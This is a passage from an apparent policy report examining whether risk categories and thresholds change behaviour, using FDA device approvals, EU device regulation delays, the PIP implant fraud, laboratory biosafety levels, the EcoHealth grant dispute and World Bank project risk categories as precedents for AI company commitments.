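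Measuring how many required studies manufacturers complete takes research that follows the same devices for many years. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which manufacturers had completed and published about one in three required studies within eight to ten years of approval. That measure is stricter than the FDA's, because a company can satisfy the agency without publishing.

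Results vary in smaller samples. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* found that five of ten required studies were complete by September 2024 and two were delayed. Results look much worse for research on children. *High-risk Therapeutic Devices Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than half of the high-risk devices approved for children from 2016 to 2021 had a required study that enrolled children, and that manufacturers had completed only one such study.

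FDA officials told GAO that trouble recruiting patients was a key reason studies were delayed. Once a device is on sale, patients can get it without joining a study, and doctors gain little from the extra paperwork. The current list supports that explanation. Eight of the 11 active studies of devices approved under a special route for rare conditions, where patients are scarce, are delayed, compared with about 13% of active studies of other devices.

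The FDA has mostly responded with help and warnings. It has advised companies to hire a recruiter or cut the price of the device being studied. In March 2019 it sent warning letters to two makers of breast implants, Mentor and Sientra, about shortcomings in their post-approval studies. Both makers' implants still have studies marked as ongoing. Medtech Insight's *FDA May Impose More "522" Studies As Post-Approval Enforcement Tool* reported that the agency planned to order 522 studies more often when companies missed their original obligations. Draft guidance that GAO described in 2015 would have treated a company without an approved 522 plan after 12 months as failing to comply, which could make its device illegal to sell. In 2021 the agency proposed tighter timetables for post-approval studies, but BioWorld reviewed its database and doubted that either the FDA or the industry could easily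 meet them.

Manufacturers must also report injuries and deaths, normally within 30 days of learning of them. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes research that traced 54.8% of late reports to three manufacturers. One of them, Becton Dickinson, said its reports came from a review, connected with a March 2020 inspection, of two million old service records. If so, inspectors helped uncover unreported incidents, although the reports then counted as late. Everhart, one of the researchers, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that much late reporting arrives in big spikes, so the FDA can't really act until after it happens.

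### Does blocking a sale work better?

Manufacturers have a strong reason to meet requirements that apply before sale, since every month of delay costs them revenue. After sale, they have a reason to delay a required study, because it costs money and might reveal a problem, while the product earns the same whether or not the study is on time. An expert quoted in the scoping review described the incentive to run a proper trial after approval as "so low".

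The evidence mostly fits this account. GAO attributed all 228 Class III clearances through 510(k) to missing regulations, not to companies evading existing ones. The FDA refused 510(k) applications for devices that already required premarket approval. GAO did find a mistake in a separate programme that let private organizations carry out initial reviews. The FDA had wrongly listed about five types of life-sustaining device as eligible. Three premarket submissions went through the programme as a result, but the FDA also reviewed all three itself.

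The FDA's device centre kept its premarket reviews on schedule after large staff cuts. It authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, compared with 120 the year before, according to MedTech Dive. ECA Academy's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* reports that the centre met its review times for every type of approval. The centre issued fewer policy documents, so it seems to have prioritized the reviews that companies were waiting for.

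The comparison is not entirely fair, because compliance before sale is nearly complete by definition. A device that fails the review can't legally be sold, and the FDA's application records don't include products sold without an application. Studies after sale are also harder to finish. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if the penalties were equal. But recruitment problems don't explain why a product can stay on sale for 17 years with a required study unfinished, when the same shortfall before approval would have kept it off the market.

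Regulators can also weaken pre-approval requirements by postponing some of them until after approval. The FDA told GAO that it tries to balance early access for patients against the risk of an unsafe or ineffective device, and that it can delay some data requirements until after approval. The scoping review reports this trend for devices used inside blood vessels, with less demanding clinical evidence at approval and more studies required afterwards. Patients may benefit from getting a useful device sooner, but they also bear the risk if the later evidence is never produced.

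### Europe's moving deadlines

The European Union's experience shows that even a legal requirement for sale may be relaxed when hospitals already use the product. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace older, looser directives. The regulation has four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and it moved a number of products into higher ones. Many surgical meshes went into Class III, and much medical software left Class I. For most devices above Class I, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor approved by a national government and paid by the manufacturer.

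Manufacturers also had to get new certificates for devices they were already selling. Governments first had to reapprove the assessors under stricter rules, and only about 20 assessors had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, the European Commission had counted 8,120 applications and 1,990 certificates issued. About 22,800 older certificates were due to expire, about 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024.

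The EU moved the deadlines several times:

- In December 2019 it gave many Class I devices that were moving to a higher class until May 2024.
- In April 2020, during the pandemic, it postponed the whole regulation by a year, to May 2021.
- In March 2023 it gave existing Class III devices and most Class IIb implants until the end of 2027, and most other existing devices until the end of 2028. The original limit had been May 2024.

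To qualify for the last extension, a manufacturer generally had to apply for its new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by that September. It also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. These conditions added deadlines well before the final one, so a company that did nothing could still lose its right to sell.

Under the 2023 law, many existing devices in the top class could still be sold in 2026 with certificates issued under the old directives, nine years after the EU adopted the stricter rules. New devices have generally had to meet the regulation since May 2021. As in the United States, the products that went longest without the stricter review were those that patients and hospitals already relied on. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision to simplify the system, which would also end the fixed five-year life of certificates.

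### Why regulators gave way

European lawmakers extended the deadline mainly to prevent shortages. If thousands of certificates had lapsed together, hospitals could have lost safe devices only because no assessor had time to examine them. For a device with no good substitute, enforcing the deadline could have harmed more patients than extending it. The argument is weaker where several certified alternatives exist, but a blanket extension covers those devices too. It also hurts companies that paid early for certification, since their slower competitors may keep selling without it.

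Shortages are a concern in the United States too. ECA Academy reports that the FDA received 51 notifications of supply shortages in 2025 and had to act on 14 of them to limit the effect on patients. These figures alone don't show that fear of shortages slowed the agency's work on Class III devices.

The reason that FDA officials gave GAO was a lack of capacity. They promised to deal with the remaining types "as resources and priorities permit" and offered no timetable. The cost was considerable. At the average figures above, reviewing the 342 Class III submissions from fiscal 2003 to 2007 under 510(k) cost the agency about

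342 × $18,200 = $6.2 million

and reviewing them all for premarket approval would have cost

342 × $870,000 = $298 million

The second figure is an upper estimate, because many companies would not have applied. It still shows why an agency with a fixed budget might postpone a regulation that would greatly increase its work.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants, which European rules had placed in Class III since 2003. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, assessed the company. PIP had the required certificate and passed its audits, but it filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

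TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the implants or the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French regulators found the unapproved silicone in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, about 300,000 or more women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court in Marseille convicted Mas and four other managers of fraud in 2013.

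The implants that patients received were different from the product the assessor had certified, but they would have appeared in a count of certificates as correctly classified, reviewed and audited. In this extreme case, announced audits made conduct look better than it was. Outside checks on AI companies carry the same risk.

Ten years earlier, in 2000, the FDA had inspected PIP's plant, when the company was making saline-filled implants for the American market, and sent a warning letter about manufacturing faults. Those implants never received premarket approval. They were a different product, so the inspection did not uncover the silicone fraud.

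In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules then in force did not generally oblige assessors to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although assessors had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. The new regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, during which the assessor must normally test samples of the product. If audits came exactly five years apart and always exposed fraud, a fraud that began at a random moment would go undetected for two and a half years on average.

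## Do biosafety levels and research thresholds change what laboratories do?

In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens mostly follow their containment rules, according to the agencies that inspect them. There are no comparable figures for other laboratories. There is even less evidence that thresholds meant to halt risky experiments do halt them. In the best-documented case, the researchers and the agency that funded them disputed for years whether a virus had crossed the threshold.

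### The four levels

Each biosafety level adds working practices, equipment and building features to the level below. The American definitions come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

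| Level | Typical use | Practice | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless bacteria | Handwashing, no food or drink | Coats, and gloves as needed | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Salmonella | Training on the particular pathogen, restricted access | Ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create droplets | Self-closing doors, equipment to sterilize waste |
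| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis | Tighter access, medical monitoring of staff | Cabinets for all open work, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward and is not recirculated |
| BSL-4 | Ebola | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, treatment of liquid waste |

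BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories depend heavily on equipment that wears out, such as fans, filters and seals, so they have to recheck their systems regularly.

The same organism may need different biosafety levels depending on what the laboratory does with it, in what volume and at what concentration, according to the trade publication Lab Manager. The scientist and the host institution assess which level the work needs, so if they are wrong about the material, they can set the level too low.

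GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) recounts that in June 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, wrongly believing they had killed them. The recipients had no reason to take precautions against live anthrax, and many workers may have been exposed. The next month, FDA researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Inspectors who visited only the official smallpox stores could not have found them.

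How binding the rules are depends on the pathogen and on who pays for the work:

- The manual is guidance, but NIH makes it a condition of its grants.
- An institution that receives NIH money for work with recombinant DNA, meaning genetic material combined from different sources, must follow a separate set of NIH guidelines and maintain a biosafety committee. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* lists the penalties. NIH can suspend or end the funding, or require its own approval before any such project at the institution begins.
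- Federal law covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories must register to hold them, whoever funds the work, and must accept inspections.

A private company that takes no federal money and works with unlisted microbes faces much weaker federal oversight. In 2009 GAO found that no single agency was responsible for biosafety in all American high-containment (BSL-3 and BSL-4) laboratories. *The Scientist* contrasted this with Britain, where a new high-containment laboratory needs approval or a licence from a central body.

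### Committees and inspectors

Institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant work must make their biosafety committees' records available to the public. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group opposed to weapons proliferation, tested whether they did. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reports that, by the group's standard, fewer than 5% of 439 committees allowed adequate public oversight.

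The survey measured openness, so it can't show how many laboratories worked at too low a level. An outsider could not tell a careful committee that refused to release its minutes from one that had no minutes because it never met. According to an article that GMWatch reposted as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), the committees and NIH offered a more charitable explanation, saying that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. NIH sent the committees two memoranda to clarify what it expected.

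Later evidence suggests that the problems went beyond a misunderstanding. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the summary of a talk at Stanford University, describes serious continuing problems in four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based partly on conversations with biosafety staff, still found that practice was uneven and depended heavily on each institution's money and expertise, and that biosafety professionals often lacked the authority to act decisively. These were the views of people in the field and do not measure the rate of compliance, but they help explain why the same level may mean different things at a rich university and a poor one.

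In March 2016 GAO reported that most of the federal departments and agencies it examined had incomplete or outdated policies for their own high-containment laboratories. They relied mainly on inspections but did not routinely report the results to senior officials, so an inspector could find a fault without anyone who controlled the budget hearing about it.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* also examined how the select agent programme responds when laboratories ship live pathogens that they believe are dead. It found that the programme had no consistent written criteria for these incidents, so it might treat similar violations differently. In later testimony with the same main title, GAO warned that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, and said it had recommended 11 improvements. At the time, more than 200 American laboratories worked with select agents.

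The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, now publishes annual statistics. It reports that the two agencies carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and that they referred one registered organization to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement service and none to the health department's inspector general. The programme describes registered laboratories as compliant overall and says none of the year's few incidents created a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

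That is encouraging, but "compliant overall" is the regulator's judgement, not a measured rate. One referral from 196 inspections could mean that serious violations are rare, or that inspectors prefer to settle them without a referral. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* grades violations as low, moderate or serious, and inspectors can instead immediately stop some or all of a laboratory's work.

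Inspectors issued 197 final reports in 2024, all within the target of 30 business days. In 2025 they issued 164, and 88% were on time. The 2025 reports took 19 business days on average, so most laboratories learned quickly what they had to fix.

### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007 British vets found foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from a research site at Pirbright. The site's two main users, the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial, both held licences to handle the virus at the highest British containment category for animal diseases. The farm's cattle had a strain that both laboratories used and that no longer circulated in the wild.

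HSE investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains. Waste water from the laboratories could contain live virus until it reached the final treatment plant, so the pipes were part of the containment. The investigators found damaged pipes, tree roots and poorly sealed manholes. Heavy rain in July may have helped the virus reach the soil, and builders' vehicles probably carried contaminated soil onto a road that passed the first infected farm. The disease reached eight sites before the outbreak ended.

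An independent review led by Brian Spratt of Imperial College London found that the institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had all known that the old drainage pipes needed replacing. They had discussed the cost at length, but nobody had provided the money.

The classification was correct, and the laboratories had much of the costly equipment it required. A shared drain was easier to neglect because each party could expect another to pay for repairs. Defra was also poorly placed to insist on them because it licensed and inspected the site while being a major customer of the institute, and it would probably have had to pay part of the bill. The government later transferred the inspections to HSE.

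### A promise to stop at tenfold growth

The closest precedent for an AI company's if-then commitment is a condition that NIH attached in 2016 to a virus research grant. NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, had awarded the grant in May 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed part of the work and money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

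In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its plan to make hybrid coronaviruses fell under the pause.

EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be dangerous. According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, EcoHealth also promised to immediately stop experiments with any hybrid that grew better by more than a specified amount, or that grew more efficiently in cells from human airways. It would also tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. In July NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply and made the growth part of the offer a condition. EcoHealth had therefore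 proposed the outline of the threshold for its own work, much as AI companies do.

The condition set the threshold at one log, which means a factor of ten:

log₁₀ (growth of the new virus / growth of the comparison virus) > 1

A virus that grew eight times better would fall below the threshold, and one that grew twelve times better would cross it. But the wording changed from one year's notice of award to the next:

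| Notice | Comparison virus | What EcoHealth had to do above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The parent strain | Stop all experiments with the viruses and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | None | Nothing, because NIH left the condition out by mistake |
| June 2018 | Wild-type strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need a special federal review |
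| July 2019 | None | Nothing, because NIAID judged that the renewed project did not need the condition |

HHS maintains that the condition applied from 2016 until the original grant period ended in May 2019, despite the omission, but the 2018 version no longer included an instruction for EcoHealth to stop. Neither version specified how to measure growth, and "immediately" had no deadline.

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due that September. EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, 22 months late and 11 days after NIH asked for it. NIH staff concluded that one experiment in Wuhan showed more than tenfold growth and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. By then the project year had been over for more than two years, so it was too late to stop that year's work.

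EcoHealth disputed almost every part of this. It set out its case in a reply to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General:

- EcoHealth said the experiment was one it had already described in its fourth-year report, which it sent in April 2018. It discussed the work with NIH by telephone that July, and NIH raised no concern about the result until well after April 2020.
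- It argued that the result did not show "growth" in the usual sense. The laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include dead and incomplete viruses, and had not measured infectious virus. The difference appeared early and had disappeared by the end, in a small number of mice.
- It said the notice of award did not contain the words "immediately notify" and set no time limit.
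- It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out after NIH renewed the grant.

The argument about measurement is serious, because genetic copies and infectious virus can differ greatly. But the condition existed so that NIH could decide whether a surprising result was dangerous. An organization that reports only after settling every doubt in its own favour removes that safeguard, and a short message to NIAID would have taken almost no effort.

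The 2016 notice did not use the word "immediately", as EcoHealth said, but the auditors relied on the June 2018 notice, which did. Which notice applied depends on when the experiment took place. EcoHealth placed it in the fourth year, which would put it under the notice from which NIH had dropped the condition, although NIAID's original letter had required a stop. NIH placed it in the fifth year, in which case EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately, but its current notice did not require it to stop.

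NIH experts thought it more likely than not that the two reports described different experiments, but according to the 2023 audit, NIH could not determine whether they did. In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, which never supplied them. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had told it 18 months earlier to stop funding the institute and that relations between the United States and China had become very tense. But HHS noted that EcoHealth's contract with the institute also lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records.

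EcoHealth's claim that it was locked out of the system was weaker. NIH's computer logs showed that EcoHealth had opened the draft in July 2019 and could have submitted it. According to HHS's summary of a congressional subcommittee's final report, EcoHealth used the system on 72 days over the next two years. The subcommittee's Democratic members, who had rejected the idea that EcoHealth caused the COVID-19 pandemic, also found the lockout claim inconsistent with the documents.

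### Who was supposed to notice

The HHS Office of Inspector General criticized NIH as well as EcoHealth. Under the department's rules, NIH should have followed up on the missing report within 30 days of the due date, but it waited almost 22 months. NIH had also never defined "immediate notification". EcoHealth never sent a separate notice because it believed its annual reports were enough. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report could not count as immediate notification, but they did not judge whether the virus had crossed the threshold.

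NIH may also have missed an earlier warning. The subcommittee's Democratic members thought the figures in both the fourth- and fifth-year reports arguably exceeded the threshold. If so, NIH had evidence of a crossing from April 2018 and did not question it for more than three years. Verification would then have failed because nobody compared the data NIH had received with the condition.

NIH had already acted against the grant for another reason. In April 2020, after allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus behind COVID-19, NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. It then ended the grant "for convenience", which the auditors found was not a valid ground. NIH withdrew the termination in July 2020 but immediately suspended the work. It later told the auditors it did not believe either disputed experiment was associated with the pandemic virus.

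After the dispute, NIH tightened the grant's terms. It required reports and partner-laboratory inspections every six months and promised to define "immediate notification." In August 2022 it ended the Wuhan institute's part in the grant, and in September 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would present evidence against each allegation, according to KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group*. In January 2025 EcoHealth dismissed its president, Peter Daszak, and offered to accept an independent monitor and give up all recombinant virus research. HHS replied that the changes came too late to be convincing. On 17 January it debarred both EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter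 Daszak* (2025). EcoHealth's ban counts from the suspension and runs until May 2029.

The penalty was severe, since debarments normally last no more than three years. But it came almost three and a half years after NIH received the disputed report. The missed notification was also only one of the grounds HHS cited, along with the late report, the inaccurate explanations and the failure to make a serious effort to get the notebooks. Other grant holders could reasonably conclude that using a vague condition as an excuse is risky, but also that NIH might take years to notice.

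### The special review that few projects reached

In December 2017 HHS replaced the funding pause with a review of individual projects. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more harmful. The review worked as follows:

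1. The funding agency, usually NIH, checked whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
2. If it was, the agency referred the proposal to HHS.
3. A group of experts from several fields weighed the risks and benefits and could suggest extra precautions.
4. The funding agency considered their recommendation and decided whether to pay for the work.

In the five years to January 2023, HHS reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The experts' recommendations were not binding.

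Three proposals may not be too few, because the definition is narrow and excludes viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and the policy did not cover privately funded work. But GAO found that HHS could not know whether it was seeing every proposal it should, because HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One official might refer a project with a small chance of producing a dangerous virus, while another might refer one only if that outcome seemed probable. The agency that wanted to fund the research decided whether to refer it, so the expert group never saw proposals that the agency had underclassified.

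EcoHealth's grants show how the first step worked. NIAID staff had instructions to "err on the side of inclusion" when passing proposals to an internal committee. NIAID assessed all three EcoHealth grants in the audit and sent none to HHS. In April 2020 its staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens in an application for work in Southeast Asia. They asked EcoHealth for details and decided within about a week that the review did not apply, without sending the proposal to the internal committee. Because that might change, they added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify them if certain results appeared. The auditors did not judge whether the decision was scientifically right. The decision left NIAID relying again on the grant holder to report unexpected results, when EcoHealth's report on the earlier grant was already seven months overdue.

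Officials also told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen, such as the virus that causes COVID-19, to the select agent list would burden hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork during an emergency. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. HHS therefore has to choose between slowing the response to a pandemic by listing the pathogen and letting some risky research escape the programme's oversight by leaving it off. Exempting diagnosis and treatment for the whole emergency would ease that choice, but Congress would have to change the law.

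### What replaced the 2017 policy

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the 2017 framework and older rules on research that others could misuse. It made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects before the funding agency made its own assessment. It also supplied the missing definition of a "reasonably anticipated" outcome, which is one that experts in the field would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, even if they are not confident that it will happen. The definition excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

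The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. It also called for grant terms under which a violation could make an institution ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. HHS had barred EcoHealth for five years, but only after building a case under its general powers. A penalty written into the grant gives laboratories clearer warning, but someone still has to detect the violation.

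Outsiders still can't easily tell how often any of these reviews happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* records that in 2023 GAO urged HHS to share more non-sensitive information about its reviews with researchers and Congress. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still conducted and funded some research of this kind within the current limits, but did not consistently disclose how it weighed the risks and benefits, or reveal how many of its projects involved these pathogens.

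## Does a project's risk category change how a development bank supervises it?

At the World Bank, projects in the top risk category get better supervision than other projects. But the Bank prepares projects much more carefully than it supervises them, and some of the riskiest projects have ended up in a lower category.

The World Bank lends mainly to governments. Its sister institution, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lends to companies and buys shares in them. Another, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), insures investors against political risks such as expropriation. All three have assigned risk categories to their projects.

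### What each category required

Until 2018 the World Bank used three main risk categories, plus a fourth for money that a local bank or fund would lend on. The fullest evidence on how they worked comes from *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010), in which the World Bank Group's own evaluation office, the Independent Evaluation Group, studied projects approved from fiscal 1999 to 2008.

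| Category | Expected harm | Main requirement before approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Severe | Full environmental impact assessment and management plan, with further plans if people would have to move or if the project affected indigenous peoples |
| B | Limited to the site and easier to manage | Narrower assessment |
| C | Little or none | Usually nothing after the first screening |
| FI | Depends on what the local lender finances | Usually a framework for assessing those investments later |

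Borrowers also had to consult the people whom Category A and B projects would affect, and publish the assessments and plans.

The category helped determine who supervised the project. Specialist advisers in each region oversaw all Category A projects and any B projects that could seriously damage the Bank's reputation. The unit for the relevant sector oversaw the other B projects, which it was also responsible for completing.

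In October 2018 the World Bank began replacing the categories with four ratings: low, moderate, substantial and high. Under the Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing*, staff confirm the rating when managers decide whether to continue preparing a project. They consider the borrower's capacity and can change the rating later, for instance if fighting breaks out near a construction site. The new scale splits the old Category B, which the evaluators had criticized for combining modest and substantial risks.

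It is not yet clear whether the new ratings have improved supervision. The World Bank (2020) expected to run the old and new systems side by side for about six more years. In November 2024 the evaluation office drew up a plan, *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), to study the new system. The Independent Evaluation Group (2025) published the plan the following August. The proposed study would examine results, borrowers' capacity and how well the Bank adapts during projects, but the plan contains no findings.

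### Which projects went into Category A

For the 2010 study, the evaluators randomly sampled 252 World Bank projects, about 18% of those in Categories A, B and FI. They found that staff had been cautious by the Bank's own norms, placing 15 projects in too high a category and only one in too low a category.

They then applied a more explicit test to 97 completed projects in Categories A and B. They scored each project's social and environmental risks separately, using a four-point scale for each of four measures:

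risk = log(magnitude + intensity + duration + sensitivity)

For social risk, the evaluators measured magnitude by the number of people affected, counting each person who had to move home as ten. On this scale, 28 of the 97 projects had risks high enough for Category A, but 8 of those 28 (29%) were in Category B. Hindsight may explain part of this underclassification, since the evaluators scored the projects after their effects had become clear. But the result also suggests that staff could follow the Bank's norms and still underclassify some of the riskiest projects.

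Staff seem to have judged risk partly by the amount of construction. Among projects with social and environmental risks both at the upper end of moderate, infrastructure projects had a 56% chance of being in Category A, compared with 15% for other projects.

Over the decade, the World Bank placed a growing share of its projects in higher-risk categories. Category A grew from 5% to 11% of projects as the Bank financed more infrastructure, and Category B grew from 38% to 51%. Category C shrank from 45% to 19%. The evaluators found no change in the projects large enough to explain the growth of Category B. New guidance accounted for some of it, but many project leaders blamed risk aversion.

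By contrast, after IFC introduced new standards in 2006, Category A fell from 6.2% to 3.6% of its projects. Category A's share of the money stayed near 12% because the average Category A project had become much larger. IFC staff described pressure from investment departments to choose Category B over A so that deals would move faster.

The Independent Evaluation Group examined a sample of 37 projects that IFC had placed in Category B and judged that the World Bank would have put 10 of them (27%) in Category A. IFC appeared to have followed its own procedures in these cases. The group reported that managers at all three institutions later agreed to discuss shared objective criteria or another clearer approach.

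In a survey, almost a fifth of World Bank project leaders said they had seen a team change a project's scope or design to keep it out of Category A. Such a change could prevent harm before supervision began, for example by moving a road away from a village, but it could also make the project look smaller only on paper and leave the people nearby with less protection. The survey does not show which was more common.

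### Strong preparation, weaker supervision

The evaluators found that quality fell once the Bank had approved a loan:

| Stage | Share of sampled projects rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| Environmental and social assessment | 90% |
| Consultation and disclosure | 93% |
| Preparation as a whole | 85% |
| Supervision by the Bank | Less than two thirds |
| Borrower's work on protective measures | 58% |

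The high scores for preparation are the best evidence in favour of the system. The Bank usually had an adequate assessment before it lent, and officials in borrowing countries said that its rules changed their plans. They said that without the rules, compensation would have gone only to people with legal title to their land, and usually only in cash. Borrowers spent about 3% of total project costs to meet the requirements.

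The risk categories never applied to development policy loans, which support a government's reforms rather than a particular project, so these loans offer a rough comparison. The Bank identified environmental and social risks in them just over half as often as the evaluation office's own experts did, according to *World Bank’s risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (2016) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank. Risks from a policy reform are harder to see than those from a dam, so the absence of categories may explain only part of the shortfall.

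The quality of supervision differed by risk category. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, staff supervised about four fifths of Category A projects well, but between a third and a half of the Category B projects that needed safeguards had inadequate supervision and monitoring.

The category does not explain all of that gap. East Asia had the highest share of Category A projects, at 23%, and also the best supervision across all categories combined, so Category A projects may look better partly because more of them were in East Asia. Large, controversial projects would also attract attention whatever their category.

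Explicit instructions also seem to have influenced the reports that staff wrote at the end of projects. On environmental results, 81% of reports on Category A projects were adequate, compared with 48% for Category B. On social results, the figure was 78% in both categories. The category seems to have made little difference there because the Bank's two social policies, on resettlement and indigenous peoples, had more explicit instructions about monitoring and reporting.

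Several incentives favoured preparation over supervision. Managers set money aside for safeguards work before approval but not for supervision afterwards. Environmental and social results counted for little in a project's final rating, so a project leader could neglect them and still get a good rating. One country director told the evaluators that "nobody wants to work on safeguards".

MIGA's supervision differed more sharply between categories. In a sample of projects at least two years old, it had visited all four in Category A but only four of the 12 in Category B. It found high-risk problems in all four Category A projects and in two of the four Category B projects it visited. It knew little about the other eight. The sample is very small, and MIGA probably chose the riskier Category B projects to visit, but it shows how problems can go unnoticed when a lower category leads to fewer visits.

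Late supervision can also make harm impossible to repair. MIGA guaranteed a power line in Africa that would affect more than 200 homesteads, although nobody had prepared a resettlement plan. Its first monitoring team arrived four years later and found that most compensation cases had gone badly. When another team visited two years later, most claimants had moved away and nobody could trace them.

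### Counting the people who had to move

Resettlement was the risk for which the Bank had some of its most detailed rules, but the evaluators could not get a total from the Bank for the number of people affected. They had to estimate it from their sample. Leaving out one unusually high year, the sampled projects affected an average of 29,976 more people each year. Since the sample was 18% of the relevant projects,

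29,976 / 0.18 = about 166,500 people a year

Projects lasted six or seven years, so at any given time, 1.0 to 1.2 million people were losing homes, land or income to projects the Bank was financing. About two fifths of them had to move.

In 20 completed projects, borrowers had expected to affect 339,519 people and affected 298,415, or 12% fewer. Borrowers can evidently reduce the harm during construction, but the Bank can confirm this only for projects where someone recorded how many people were affected.

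Five years later, in March 2015, the Bank reached a similar conclusion about its records when it published internal reviews of more than two decades of projects that might involve resettlement. The Bank found that staff had often documented their oversight poorly or not at all, had not always made sure that borrowers carried out protective measures, and had failed to identify some projects as high-risk. It could not reliably tell from its files how many people had moved or what had happened to them afterwards.

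### The loan to Dinant

In December 2008 IFC approved a $30 million loan to Dinant, a palm oil and food company in Honduras, as part of a $75 million expansion. It put the project in Category B because it believed that good industry practice could deal with the few specific impacts it had identified, that Dinant bought land only from willing sellers, and that the area contained no ancestral lands of indigenous peoples.

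IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about IFC and MIGA, disagreed. Its *CAO Audit of IFC Investment in Corporación Dinant S.A. de C.V., Honduras* (2013) concluded that a proper review would have put the project in Category A. Between 2000 and 2008, published sources had reported at least ten roadblocks in the valley over peasant groups' land claims. They also reported disputes between Dinant's owner and the Garífuna, an indigenous people. The World Bank itself had published a map in 2007 showing Garífuna communities near Dinant's land.

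IFC also neglected duties that applied to Category B projects. It published its own summary of the risks but not Dinant's full assessment. The ombudsman found no evidence that anyone had consulted the communities closest to the plantations. IFC said consultation was unnecessary because the project would not harm local communities. But IFC had already acknowledged that some harm was possible when it chose Category B instead of C.

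The risk then grew quickly. In May 2009 peasant groups occupied one of Dinant's properties, and in June the government expropriated part of another. That month the press reported that a peasant leader negotiating over land had been shot, and days later the country's president was ousted. In August Dinant told IFC that court orders were delaying mortgages on two more properties. IFC's investment staff knew about the land disputes but did not keep their environmental and social colleagues informed. In November they paid out $15 million, relying on assurances Dinant had given five months earlier.

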